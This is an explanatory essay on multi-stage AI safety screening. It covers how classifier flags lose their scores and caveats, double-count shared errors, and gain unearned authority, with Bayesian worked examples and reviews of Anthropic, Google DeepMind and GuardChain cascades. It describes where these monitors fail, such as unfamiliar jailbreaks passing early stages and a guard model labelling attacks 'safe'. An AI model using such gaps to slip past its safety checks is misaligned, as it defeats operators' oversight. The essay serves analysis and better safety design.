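# How weak safety signals gain unearned authority in multi-stage AI systems

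## How a multi-stage AI safety system turns scores into actions

Companies that offer AI models to the public check what people ask the models and what the models answer. Thorough checking is slow and expensive, so many systems do it in stages. A program that needs little computation examines every request, a slower and more accurate program examines the requests the first one flags, and a person may look at the few that remain. Engineers call this a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation discarded most of the negative examples and left the heavier computation for ambiguous cases.

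Every stage after the first depends on results from earlier ones. The first stage may produce only a hint that something is wrong. By the time that hint reaches a person, it may look like a finding, even if nobody has checked it.

### One request through four stages

The following request and its numbers are invented. A nurse on a night shift asks a general-purpose chat assistant, "What dose of paracetamol is toxic for a 60 kg adult? My patient may have taken her tablets twice." Earlier in the conversation, the nurse asked for help with a ward rota.

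The first stage is a keyword rule that receives only the newest message. It finds "toxic" and "dose" and passes the message on with a note of the match. The rule is a detector, meaning any rule, classifier or model that examines content or behaviour and reports possible harm. Keyword detectors like this are in use. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a clinical decision-support tool that screens the clinician's text before any language model receives it and refuses several kinds of dosing request, including requests for lethal doses. Its rule needs two signals, a word that marks a request and a word that marks a hazard, because a rule that used only the hazard word would reject ordinary case notes. The screen made no errors in a small test of 21 prompts. The nurse's question contains both signals, so a similar rule would probably refuse it.

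The second stage is a classifier, a small statistical model trained on labelled examples. It receives the same message and returns a score of 0.58 for the category "poisoning". Such a score may or may not be a true probability. Because it exceeds the operators' threshold of 0.5, the system attaches a yes-or-no flag to the message. It sends the flag and the category name to the next stage, but not the score.

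The third stage is a guard model, a larger model trained to judge whether prompts or responses are harmful. It receives the flag and the whole conversation, including the rota. It outputs a short assessment: the question is probably clinical, the user's occupation is unconfirmed, and a person should review the case. But the review queue stores only a category and a priority. The software sets the priority by counting how many detectors have fired, so the entry becomes "Poisoning, high".

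A human reviewer then opens the queue. If she reads the conversation, the sentence about the patient will probably be enough for her to decide the case. But with forty seconds per case, she may read only the queue entry, which gives her less information than the guard model had. She never sees the most informative output of the earlier stages, the judgement that the question was probably clinical.

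A handoff occurs when one stage passes a result, along with any accompanying information, to the next. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, because the next component acts on what it receives. They also explain that doubt is easily lost in a handoff because an interface usually accepts a single choice in a fixed format, so a near-tie between two options can produce exactly the same output as a confident decision.

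### What a flag leaves out

OpenAI's content-checking service returns a score for each category of harm and a yes-or-no field named "flagged", according to its reference page, *Moderations*. In a post on the company's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. A program that stores only the "flagged" field cannot distinguish that image from one that scored 0.99. In a talk on DoorDash's moderation system, published by InfoQ, the speaker advises engineers to ask a language model for a score instead of a yes or no, so that the system can respond differently to different scores.

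Keeping the score helps only if the recipient also knows which detector produced it and for what task. Even then, the chance that a flagged request is harmful depends on how rare harmful requests are.

### GuardChain, a simple real example

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built GuardChain, a three-stage filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The first stage is a list of text patterns. The second is a classifier that uses word and character frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor. The third is a compact neural network that needs a graphics processor.

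Every stage returns a verdict, a score between 0 and 1 and, optionally, some further data. There are three possible verdicts: block, allow and escalate, which means sending the prompt to the next stage. The decision boundary lies at 0.5 with a margin of 0.15 on either side:

- above 0.65, block;
- below 0.35, allow;
- anything between, escalate.

The nurse's prompt, which scored 0.58, would therefore go on to the next stage. The scheme saves a great deal of computing on prompts similar to the training data, since only 1.9% of those prompts reach the neural network.

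These savings come with lower accuracy. Majhi and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. The second-stage classifier scored 0.968 alone, but only 0.909 with the pattern list in front of it. The list settled about 18% of the prompts by itself, so those prompts never reached the more accurate classifier.

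The failure was larger when the test prompts came from sources absent from the training data. The first two stages passed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72.2%) as harmless. Adding the neural network caught only 397 of these, because most of the others had scored well below 0.35 and so never reached it. Escalating doubtful cases helps only when the detector gives doubtful scores to the prompts it gets wrong. When run alone on every prompt, the network caught 97.5% of the attacks but also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

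GuardChain's tests also show that a score means little on its own. The best threshold for the second-stage classifier was 0.33 for jailbreaks, 0.15 for toxic language and 0.68 for a combined dataset, so a score of 0.4 would be flagged under the first two thresholds but pass under the third. When the researchers applied the fixed margin to toxic language, the pipeline escalated 99.5% of the samples.

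### The ladder of actions

GuardChain can only block, allow or escalate. Larger systems have more options, and a mistake does more harm when the action is more severe. The table shows what each option would mean for the nurse.

| Action | What happens | Cost to the nurse if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system stores the flag and answers as usual | Nothing at once, though the record may count later |
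| Escalate | A more careful or more powerful stage examines the request | Delay, and perhaps a stranger reading her conversation |
| Fall back | A less capable model answers | A weaker answer |
| Block | Nobody answers | She has to look elsewhere while the patient waits |
| Suspend | The operator closes her account | No access until an appeal succeeds |
| Report | The operator informs the police or another authority | An inquiry that the operator can no longer call off |

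One company may use nearly the full range of actions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detection, then review by trained staff, then account bans. It also describes deeper investigation of a small number of cases, and notice to the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. For apparent child sexual abuse material, OpenAI bans the account and reports it to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports.

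How reliable a flag needs to be depends on the action it triggers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When the small first classifier flags an exchange, as it does for about 10% of traffic, the exchange goes to a larger classifier rather than being refused, so the designers could accept many false alarms at the first stage. The same flag would be a poor basis for closing an account. Problems can arise when someone connects an old flag to a new, harsher action without checking how reliable the flag is.

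### Evidentiary standing and authority

A signal's evidentiary standing, or standing, is how strongly it supports a claim, given what the detector examined and how reliable the detector is. A signal's authority is how much it determines what a later stage does. In a sound system, the two match. Authority is unearned when it exceeds the signal's standing.

A claim's standing can grow as it moves along the chain, and Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) give a strict account of when it does in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They treat the support for a claim as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the claim only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. Passing the claim through a tool or another model adds neither, even if the software files the result under "observations". Romanchuk and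 Bondar contrast systems that grade a claim by the channel it came through with systems that grade it by the kind of source that produced it.

For the nurse's request, a reviewer who reads the full conversation adds observations, as does a hospital that confirms her employment. Changing "possible poisoning" to "poisoning detected" or moving the entry into a high-priority column adds no observations.

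Romanchuk and Bondar go further and hold that a language model's output can never count as an observation, however good the model. That is too strict for safety screening, because a second detector with known error rates on clinical questions is a validated test, and its result is new evidence even though a statistical model produced it. The result adds less if the second detector fails on the same cases as the first. Majhi and colleagues compared the errors of a word-frequency classifier with those of their neural network and found an overlap of only 23% on familiar kinds of prompt, so agreement between those two adds a good deal of evidence, much more than agreement between two detectors that respond to the same alarming word.

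A weak signal gains unearned authority in four main ways. A summary may leave out a caveat such as "unverified". *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found in experiments that this kind of omission made monitoring models more willing to approve risky actions. The system may also reduce a score to a yes or no, so that 0.58 and 0.99 look the same. It may count one piece of evidence several times, as when the word "toxic" triggers both the keyword rule and the classifier, and the queue records two alarms. Or someone may use a signal to answer a question the detector wasn't designed for, for instance by treating a flag for a dangerous topic as evidence of a dangerous person.

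Reusing a "safe" label for a different purpose can also give it too much authority. Majhi and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on their jailbreak prompts, and it scored an F1 of zero. Its 14 categories of harmful content do not include attempts to manipulate a model, so it labeled essentially every attack "safe". The label was correct within those categories, but an operator who took it to mean "no attack" would have let nearly every attack through.

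### Acting on a signal and believing it

Weak evidence can justify strong precautions. If a request has a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe and refusing it would do little harm, refusing is reasonable even when the request is almost certainly innocent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a policy of this kind. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic deliberately extended the fallback to a "safety margin" of requests that it considers very likely benign.

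*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured the width of the margin at the model's launch in June 2026. The system rerouted 243 of 500 common health questions, or 48.6%. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to the weaker model, while the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer from Fable 5. No one independently judged whether the questions were harmless, and the study's design cannot separate the effect of disease vocabulary from the effect of subject matter. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic now offers clinicians more help but keeps toxicology among the topics that fall back, and the nurse's question is both clinical and toxicological.

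These fallbacks don't imply that the user meant harm, so they should be recorded as something like "rerouted as a precaution, probably benign", not "user sought information on poisons". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists past or repeat violations among the factors the company considers when choosing an enforcement action. In any system with such a rule, a precaution misrecorded as a violation counts against the user the next time. Even when recorded correctly, a precaution can last longer than the reason for it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back, and the flag may have come from a file or search result rather than from anything the user typed.

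A good signal can also lose authority on its way through the system. Suppose another user names a victim, a date and a poison he has already bought, and the guard model's assessment quotes all three. If the queue shows only a category and a priority, his entry reads "Poisoning, high", just like the nurse's. A reviewer who has dismissed thirty such entries that evening may dismiss his as well.

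## What theory says about passing a signal on

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged request is harmful, based on the detector's error rates and how rare harmful requests are. It also shows how much a second stage can add.

### A rare harm, in odds

The numbers in this example are invented. One request in 10,000 is harmful (the base rate). A classifier flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5.5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). In a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 55,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 560, or 0.18%, is therefore correct, a share called the positive predictive value.

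The calculation is easier to extend in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 1 in 5, and Bayes' rule then needs only a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a flag occurs in harmful cases than in harmless ones, here 0.99 / 0.055 = 18. The flag raises the odds of harm from 1:9,999 to 18:9,999, which is again a probability of 0.18%, so the request is still almost certainly harmless.

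The classifier sends its flags to a guard model, which confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 95. The odds that a confirmed request is harmful become 18 × 95 = 1,710 to 9,999, a probability of 14.6%. The guard model removes nearly all the false alarms and loses five real cases, leaving about 94 harmful requests and 550 harmless ones.

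That 1% error rate has to hold for harmless requests that the classifier has already flagged. These are the confusing ones, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic may be far too low. Suppose the guard model repeats half of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because both respond to the word "toxic", and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. Its likelihood ratio drops from 95 to 1.9, and the final probability is only 0.34%. A reviewer would see "confirmed by a second model" in either case.

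### How often detectors share errors

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared errors in systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. The test set contained 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A layer of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. This layer and one of the judges both missed the same action 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

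In Yang's systems any layer can stop an action, so shared misses do the damage. In the chain of classifier and guard model, a harmless request reaches the queue only if both wrongly flag it, so shared false alarms do. The arithmetic is the same. For two errors with probabilities p1 and p2 and correlation r, the chance that both occur is

p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the successes of two steps, and it holds equally for failures. Applied to Yang's two judges, it gives a correlation of about 0.43. The paper also uses the formula to show that accurate confidence at every step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole chain. In its example, a single coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds. A stated confidence of 50% is right for each step, and multiplying the two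 gives 25% for the chain. But the chain succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

Adding more judges helps little when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have average correlation r, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten different judges worth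 3.51 independent ones.

Choosing better or more varied models is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Yang's result suggests pairing a model with a different kind of detector, but that can fail too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate kind of judging model, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Yang's tests detected no correlation between the text patterns and the judges, but they could not establish independence, and no attacker was trying to evade both. The patterns also missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions they did not target, which limits their use as a second detector even if their errors are independent.

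A detector's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a system. Yang gave the pattern layer extra rules that cut its misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the combined system caught nothing new because every panel of three judges already caught those cases. Miss rates also depended on how escalations were scored. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if sending a case to a human counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not. The right figure depends on what the human then does, and the study had no data on that.

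*SAGE* (2026) puts a limit on what extra layers can guarantee. Suppose a common cause, such as shared training data, makes all layers unreliable in at most 1% of cases, and their errors are otherwise independent. The chance that every layer misses is then at most 1% plus the product of the separate miss rates. Adding layers shrinks only the product, so this bound never falls below 1%. Operators also cannot rely on disagreement to find shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these errors can be internally consistent and leave no contradiction to detect.

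### Counting one report twice

The extreme case of a shared error is the same evidence arriving twice. Suppose the guard model receives the classifier's flag and returns "harmful" without reading the request. If the queue software treats this answer as coming from a second, equally good detector, it multiplies the odds by 18 again. The odds become 324 to 9,999, a probability of about 3%, when the correct probability is still 0.18%.

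Engineers who combine sensor readings have long dealt with this problem. Suppose two radar stations estimate an aircraft's distance, each with an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the standard method adds the precisions (one divided by the variance), and the combined variance is 2. But if the second station only relayed the first one's estimate, the true variance is still 4. In a network where stations exchange estimates, a station can receive its own estimate back and count it again. The stated error then shrinks with each round, even though no station has taken a new measurement.

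In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious remedy, covariance intersection, for cases where nobody knows how far the errors overlap. It takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of their sum:

1/V = w/V1 + (1 − w)/V2, with w between 0 and 1

For the two stations this gives a variance of 4, whatever the weight. If neither input's stated variance is too low, the combined variance isn't either, however strongly the inputs are correlated. The drawback is that independent stations also get 4, when the correct variance is 2. The method is more useful when the estimates have several dimensions, for instance when one station measures distance well and the other measures direction well.

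A similar rule for flags would raise each likelihood ratio to a weight, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, two flags that each have a likelihood ratio of 18 give √18 × √18 = 18, and the probability stays at 0.18%. The proof for variances does not carry over to yes-or-no flags, but the rule prevents a copied flag from raising the total. Measuring the overlap is better where possible, since an operator who knows that the guard model's errors are mostly not shared can justifiably use the 14.6% figure.

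### When acting on 0.18% is right

How probable harm must be before a system acts depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_fp be the cost of acting on a harmless request and C_fn the cost of failing to act on a harmful one. If the probability of harm is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average and doing nothing costs p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A flagged request has a 0.18% chance of being harmful, so the flag is enough to act on. Over a million requests, the false alarms do about 55,000 units of harm, while the 99 harmful requests would have done 99,000. The rule assumes that the action prevents the harm completely and that both kinds of harm can be measured in the same units. Both assumptions are doubtful for a fallback to a weaker model,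 which may still give a harmful answer.

The record should still show 0.18%. Suppose the operator later considers suspending the account and judges a miss to be only 50 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. The threshold rises to about 2%. A single flag leaves the probability well below that, and so does adding a flag from the guard model that repeats half of the classifier's mistakes. But the double-counted 3% would exceed the threshold, and a record that read only "harmful request, blocked" would also lead to a suspension. In both cases the operator would suspend someone on evidence too weak to meet its own threshold.

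### What a threshold discards

The likelihood ratio of 18 is an average over all flagged requests. If the flag covers every score above 0.5, the scores beneath it might be spread like this, again with invented numbers:

| Score | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 9% | 4.5% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 30% | 0.9% | 33 | 0.33% |
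| Above 0.95 | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 5.7% |
| Any flag | 99% | 5.5% | 18 | 0.18% |

A request that scored 0.58, as the nurse's did, has a 0.02% chance of being harmful, which is below even the 0.1% threshold for a minor precaution. An operator who had kept the scores would take no action on requests in that score band. This would avoid about 45,000 of the 55,000 false alarms but would miss nine more harmful requests.

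Information theory has a general result about what is lost when a score becomes a flag, the data processing inequality. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. Let H be whether the request is harmful, S the score, and F anything that a later stage computes from S alone. Then

I(H; F) ≤ I(H; S)

so no processing of the score can add information about the original question, however capable the model that does it. A language model that receives only "Poisoning, high" may write three fluent paragraphs about the risk, but it has no more to go on than those two words.

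The inequality does not apply to a stage that reads the source directly, such as a guard model that is given the conversation. A later stage can also use the same information better, for example by applying the correct base rate.

### Information cascades

Evidence can also stop accumulating when every stage does examine the case for itself. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describe how this happens when people decide in sequence and see what earlier people did. The second paper gives the example of a journal referee who learns that other journals have already rejected a manuscript. Each rejection pushes the next referee towards rejecting it too.

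In their simplest model, restated for safety review, several reviewers judge one case in turn. The case is initially as likely to be harmful as innocent. Each reviewer forms an impression that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier decisions, but not the reasons for them.

1. The first reviewer follows her own impression and blocks the request.
2. The second also blocks if his impression agrees. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
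3. If both have blocked, the third should block even if the request looks harmless to her, because the two decisions together outweigh her one impression.
4. Her decision therefore reveals nothing about her impression. The fourth reviewer faces exactly the choice she faced, and so does everyone after him.

If each reviewer's own impression is right with probability p, an information cascade settles on the right answer with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). When p is 70%, this gives 75%, so a hundred reviewers are only about five percentage points more accurate than one. If the reviewers could see one another's impressions, a large group would almost certainly reach the right answer.

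Each reviewer has reasoned correctly. The mistake comes later, when someone reads ten decisions to block as ten opinions.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys three decades of work on when cascades form. Much depends on how many actions are available. If people can choose from a continuous range, a small difference in what they know usually changes what they do, so later people can infer what they knew from their choices. Passing on a score instead of a flag has the same advantage. Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it copy one another despite having a continuous range of choices, because only the exactly right choice earns a reward.

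The order of decisions matters too. If the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone after may copy that person's decision, and the group then uses only one person's information. The survey mentions an old precaution from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where the most senior judges voted last. Safety systems usually put their least accurate detector first to reduce costs, which also makes later stages less likely to copy it. A guard model that is much more accurate than the classifier can also break a cascade, because its own assessment outweighs the classifier's flag. The danger is greatest among stages of similar quality, such as a row of reviewers or several copies of one model.

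Language models do herd when they see one another's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48 unfamiliar ones. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and others did not. When the list was sorted by that count, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for all 13 models. Reasoning models herded less than others. The models moved further from their independent choices than people had in a similar experiment with music downloads, though the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. Choosing songs is also a weak stand-in for judging harm, because a request may itself contain enough information to decide whether it is harmful.

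### Uncertainty absorption

The cascade models assume that each person knows how the others reached their decisions and allows for it. In most organisations the recipient of a report cannot do that. James March and Herbert Simon called this problem uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). It occurs when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on only the inference. The recipient can do little to check it and must trust the sender, so the sender gains influence over the decision.

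March and Simon did not consider this a defect in itself, because an organisation in which everyone rereads the raw data would get little done. An organisation also sometimes needs one official estimate, such as a sales forecast, so that all departments plan for the same number. March and Simon expected more absorption near the source when the data are complex and the organisation's shared vocabulary is poor. A queue that accepts only a category and a priority has a very poor vocabulary. In the nurse's case, the software that counted alarms had the most influence over the reviewer, although it had less information than the guard model.

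Their account explains why a summary gains authority without anyone lying or blundering. It gives no test for when the summary deserves that authority.

### Semantic laundering and the self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar set such a test for software by requiring a new observation or a validated rule. They call a breach of this requirement semantic laundering, in which a weakly supported claim crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as strongly supported. In one of their examples, a model suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65, the software files the suggestion as an observation, and the system may then state the diagnosis without qualification. The diagnosis may well be correct. Laundering concerns the status of a claim, so it differs from hallucination, in which a model produces false content.

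To prevent it, Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three classes:

- Observers report the state of the world, as sensors and database queries do. Their results count as observations.
- Computations transform existing observations by fixed rules, as sorting and filtering do. Their results also count.
- Generators produce new claims, as language models do. Their results never count.

Their "theorem of inevitable self-licensing" covers systems that ignore these classes. It assumes that the system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable statements, accepts every tool result as an observation, and decides whether to assert, qualify or refuse a claim by a procedure that model-generated statements can influence. In the proof, an agent's model makes a claim and asks a tool to assess it. The tool passes the claim to another language model and returns that model's opinion. The system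 files the opinion as an observation and uses it to decide the status of the original claim, so one generated statement has helped to license another.

Romanchuk and Bondar limit the result to systems that satisfy the assumptions, and they consider such systems the dominant design. The result does not apply to an architecture that labels generators and keeps their output out of the observations.

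The proof shows that one model's output can affect the status of another's claim, but not that the new status is wrong. Suppose the assessing model approves every claim it receives, true or false. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, which is the clearest case of laundering. If it instead approves 95% of true claims and 1% of false ones, the ratio is 95. Both systems satisfy all three assumptions. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a better model cannot solve the problem because the fault lies in the architecture. That is true of a system that keeps no record of where a claim came from, but the amount of evidence an approval provides still depends on the assessing model's error rates and on how far its errors overlap with the first model's.

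### Can a model's output count as evidence?

The rule that generators never count is too strict for a tested classifier. A smoke alarm also makes mistakes, yet Romanchuk and Bondar would presumably class it as an observer. People have tested how often it sounds with and without smoke, and those results can be used to work out how much an alarm should change the odds of a fire. The same kind of testing works for a classifier's flag. Romanchuk and Bondar do accept rules whose correctness has been established from outside, and labelled test cases are outside the model. But their examples are derivations, verified algorithms and axioms, and they exclude anything that rests on "stochastic generation". Taken strictly, that standard would also exclude most medical tests, which rest on measured frequencies rather than proof.

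Their position is stronger for open-ended opinions. When a general-purpose model is prompted to "assess the risk" and the model returns "High risk", usually nobody has measured its error rate on that question, and a fluent explanation cannot replace that measurement. The system should therefore store the answer as a hypothesis.

A measured likelihood ratio may not hold for cases unlike those in the test, as GuardChain's failure on unfamiliar attacks showed. Attackers can also search for prompts that a classifier misses, so the operator has to keep measuring the ratio as the traffic changes.

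### How errors pass between agents

Several recent models try to calculate how an error made by one AI agent affects those that receive its output. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, present HalluProp, which estimates the risk of hallucination before any agent has answered. It uses a "noisy-OR" formula. An agent avoids error only if it makes no mistake of its own and takes over none from the agents that send it messages:

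risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − transmission × sender's risk)

with one more factor of the last kind for every further sender. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use the same form while the agents are running, and take as the transmission term the receiver's own report of how far it accepted the message.

Suppose a sender has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the receiver has a 5% chance of making its own mistake. If the receiver accepts 80% of wrong messages, its total risk is 28%. If it accepts only 20%, its total risk is 11%. Critical reading can bring the receiver's total risk below the sender's, as Liu and colleagues prove, but never below the receiver's own 5%. Increasing the sender's risk either raises the receiver's total risk or leaves it unchanged.

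The formula also assumes that errors from different senders are independent, so it again double-counts errors that share a source. With two such senders and 80% acceptance, the formula gives a 42% risk that the receiver adopts an error. If both senders copied one earlier message, which the receiver accepts or rejects once, the true risk is 24%.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) allows for the possibility that a receiver corrects a sender's error. Its model, IE-Prop, learns two effects for each message, one for when the sender is right and one for when it is wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk of error. Either effect can raise or lower the receiver's log-odds of error. A wrong message can therefore bring the receiver's risk below 5% if it prompts the receiver to recheck its work, and a receiver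 that overrules a correct message can become more likely to be wrong.

Ganguly and colleagues tested whether the risk estimates were higher for wrong final answers than for right ones. On two sets of questions, IE-Prop did this better than an estimate from the receiver's own text in 46 of 54 comparisons. PropUQ-MAS did better in some settings, mostly with the largest of the three models, all of which were small. IE-Prop also needs the receiver's finished answer, so it can help decide which cases to run again but cannot flag a risk before the receiver answers. Its learned effects are statistical associations, so they do not prove that a message caused or corrected an error.

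A model of a safety chain has to allow for correction, because operators add a second stage so that it can overturn the first stage's mistakes. Fitting such a model would be harder than it was in these studies, which used questions and programming tasks with known answers. Operators seldom learn whether a flag was right, so they would first need people to label a sample of cases, including some that no detector had flagged.

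## What developers' documents say a flag triggers

Developers publish a good deal about what happens after a detector flags a request, but very little about how often the flags are correct. Their papers, help pages and system cards (the safety reports they issue with new models) still let readers compare how much each company relies on weak signals to make decisions.

### Anthropic's two-stage cascade

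The cascade whose first classifier flags about 10% of traffic was an intermediate design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The final design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

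Anthropic tested the design on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system's decisions were not enforced. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two stages together marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

If the probe could refuse requests by itself, the same threshold would produce 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic would have to raise the threshold, and the probe would then miss more harmful exchanges. Because a false alarm only triggers a second check, a weak detector with a low threshold is good enough for the first stage. In the intermediate design, Anthropic set that threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of exchanges in which its testers had tried to get past the safeguards.

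The second classifier never examines the 94.5% of traffic that the probe lets through. The probe therefore has full authority to clear an exchange but cannot refuse one alone. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. The weights add up to 1, as they do in the cautious rule for combining flags whose errors may overlap. If both detectors give a probability of 0.9, the result is also 0.9, so a classifier that only repeated the probe's output would not raise the combined probability. The designers adopted the average because it caught more jailbreaks, but it also prevents double counting.

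The formula gives the probe a lot of influence over the decision. For example, if the probe gives a probability of 0.99 and the system refuses anything above 0.5 (both numbers are invented), the classifier would have to give a probability below 0.004 to prevent the refusal. That may be too much influence for scientific requests, because an earlier version of the probe flagged harmless ones more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

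In about 7,000 exchanges with testers trying to extract harmful information, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This is probably because the probe uses the guarded model's internal state, while both classifiers use the text. As expected when two signals share fewer errors, combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute.

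But all 7,000 exchanges were attempts to obtain something harmful, so the low correlation is evidence only that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. Both might still raise false alarms on the same harmless requests because they react to the same alarming vocabulary, in which case combining them would not protect someone like the nurse.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind gives its probe more authority. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks, and the cascade has two thresholds:

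- at or below the lower threshold, the probe's verdict of "harmless" stands;
- at or above the upper threshold, its verdict of "harmful" stands;
- between them, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

When the language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade sent it about 8% of cases. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every case.

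Anthropic's cascade checks an exchange a second time however high the probe's score is, whereas Google DeepMind's accepts the probe's result without a second check if the score is high enough. Skipping that check saves computing on the clearest cases, but it means nothing can correct a high score that is wrong, which was also GuardChain's main weakness.

The two cascades also treat the probe's score differently after escalation. Anthropic keeps it as part of the final score, while Google DeepMind uses it only to choose the judge. There, the language model returns a verdict without a score, so a later stage could not distinguish a near-tie from an obvious case.

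Google DeepMind chose its thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. Harmful cyber prompts closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems and even ordinary coding requests. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the paper does not specify whether the deployed version uses the cascade or what users experience after a flag.

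### The Fable 5 fallback

Anthropic made the opposite choice about false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its launch announcement described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

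Anthropic later wrote that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A flag from the biology classifier was probably good evidence that a request concerned biology but very poor evidence that it was dangerous. Anthropic blocked requests for being about biology because it could not yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content. It described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

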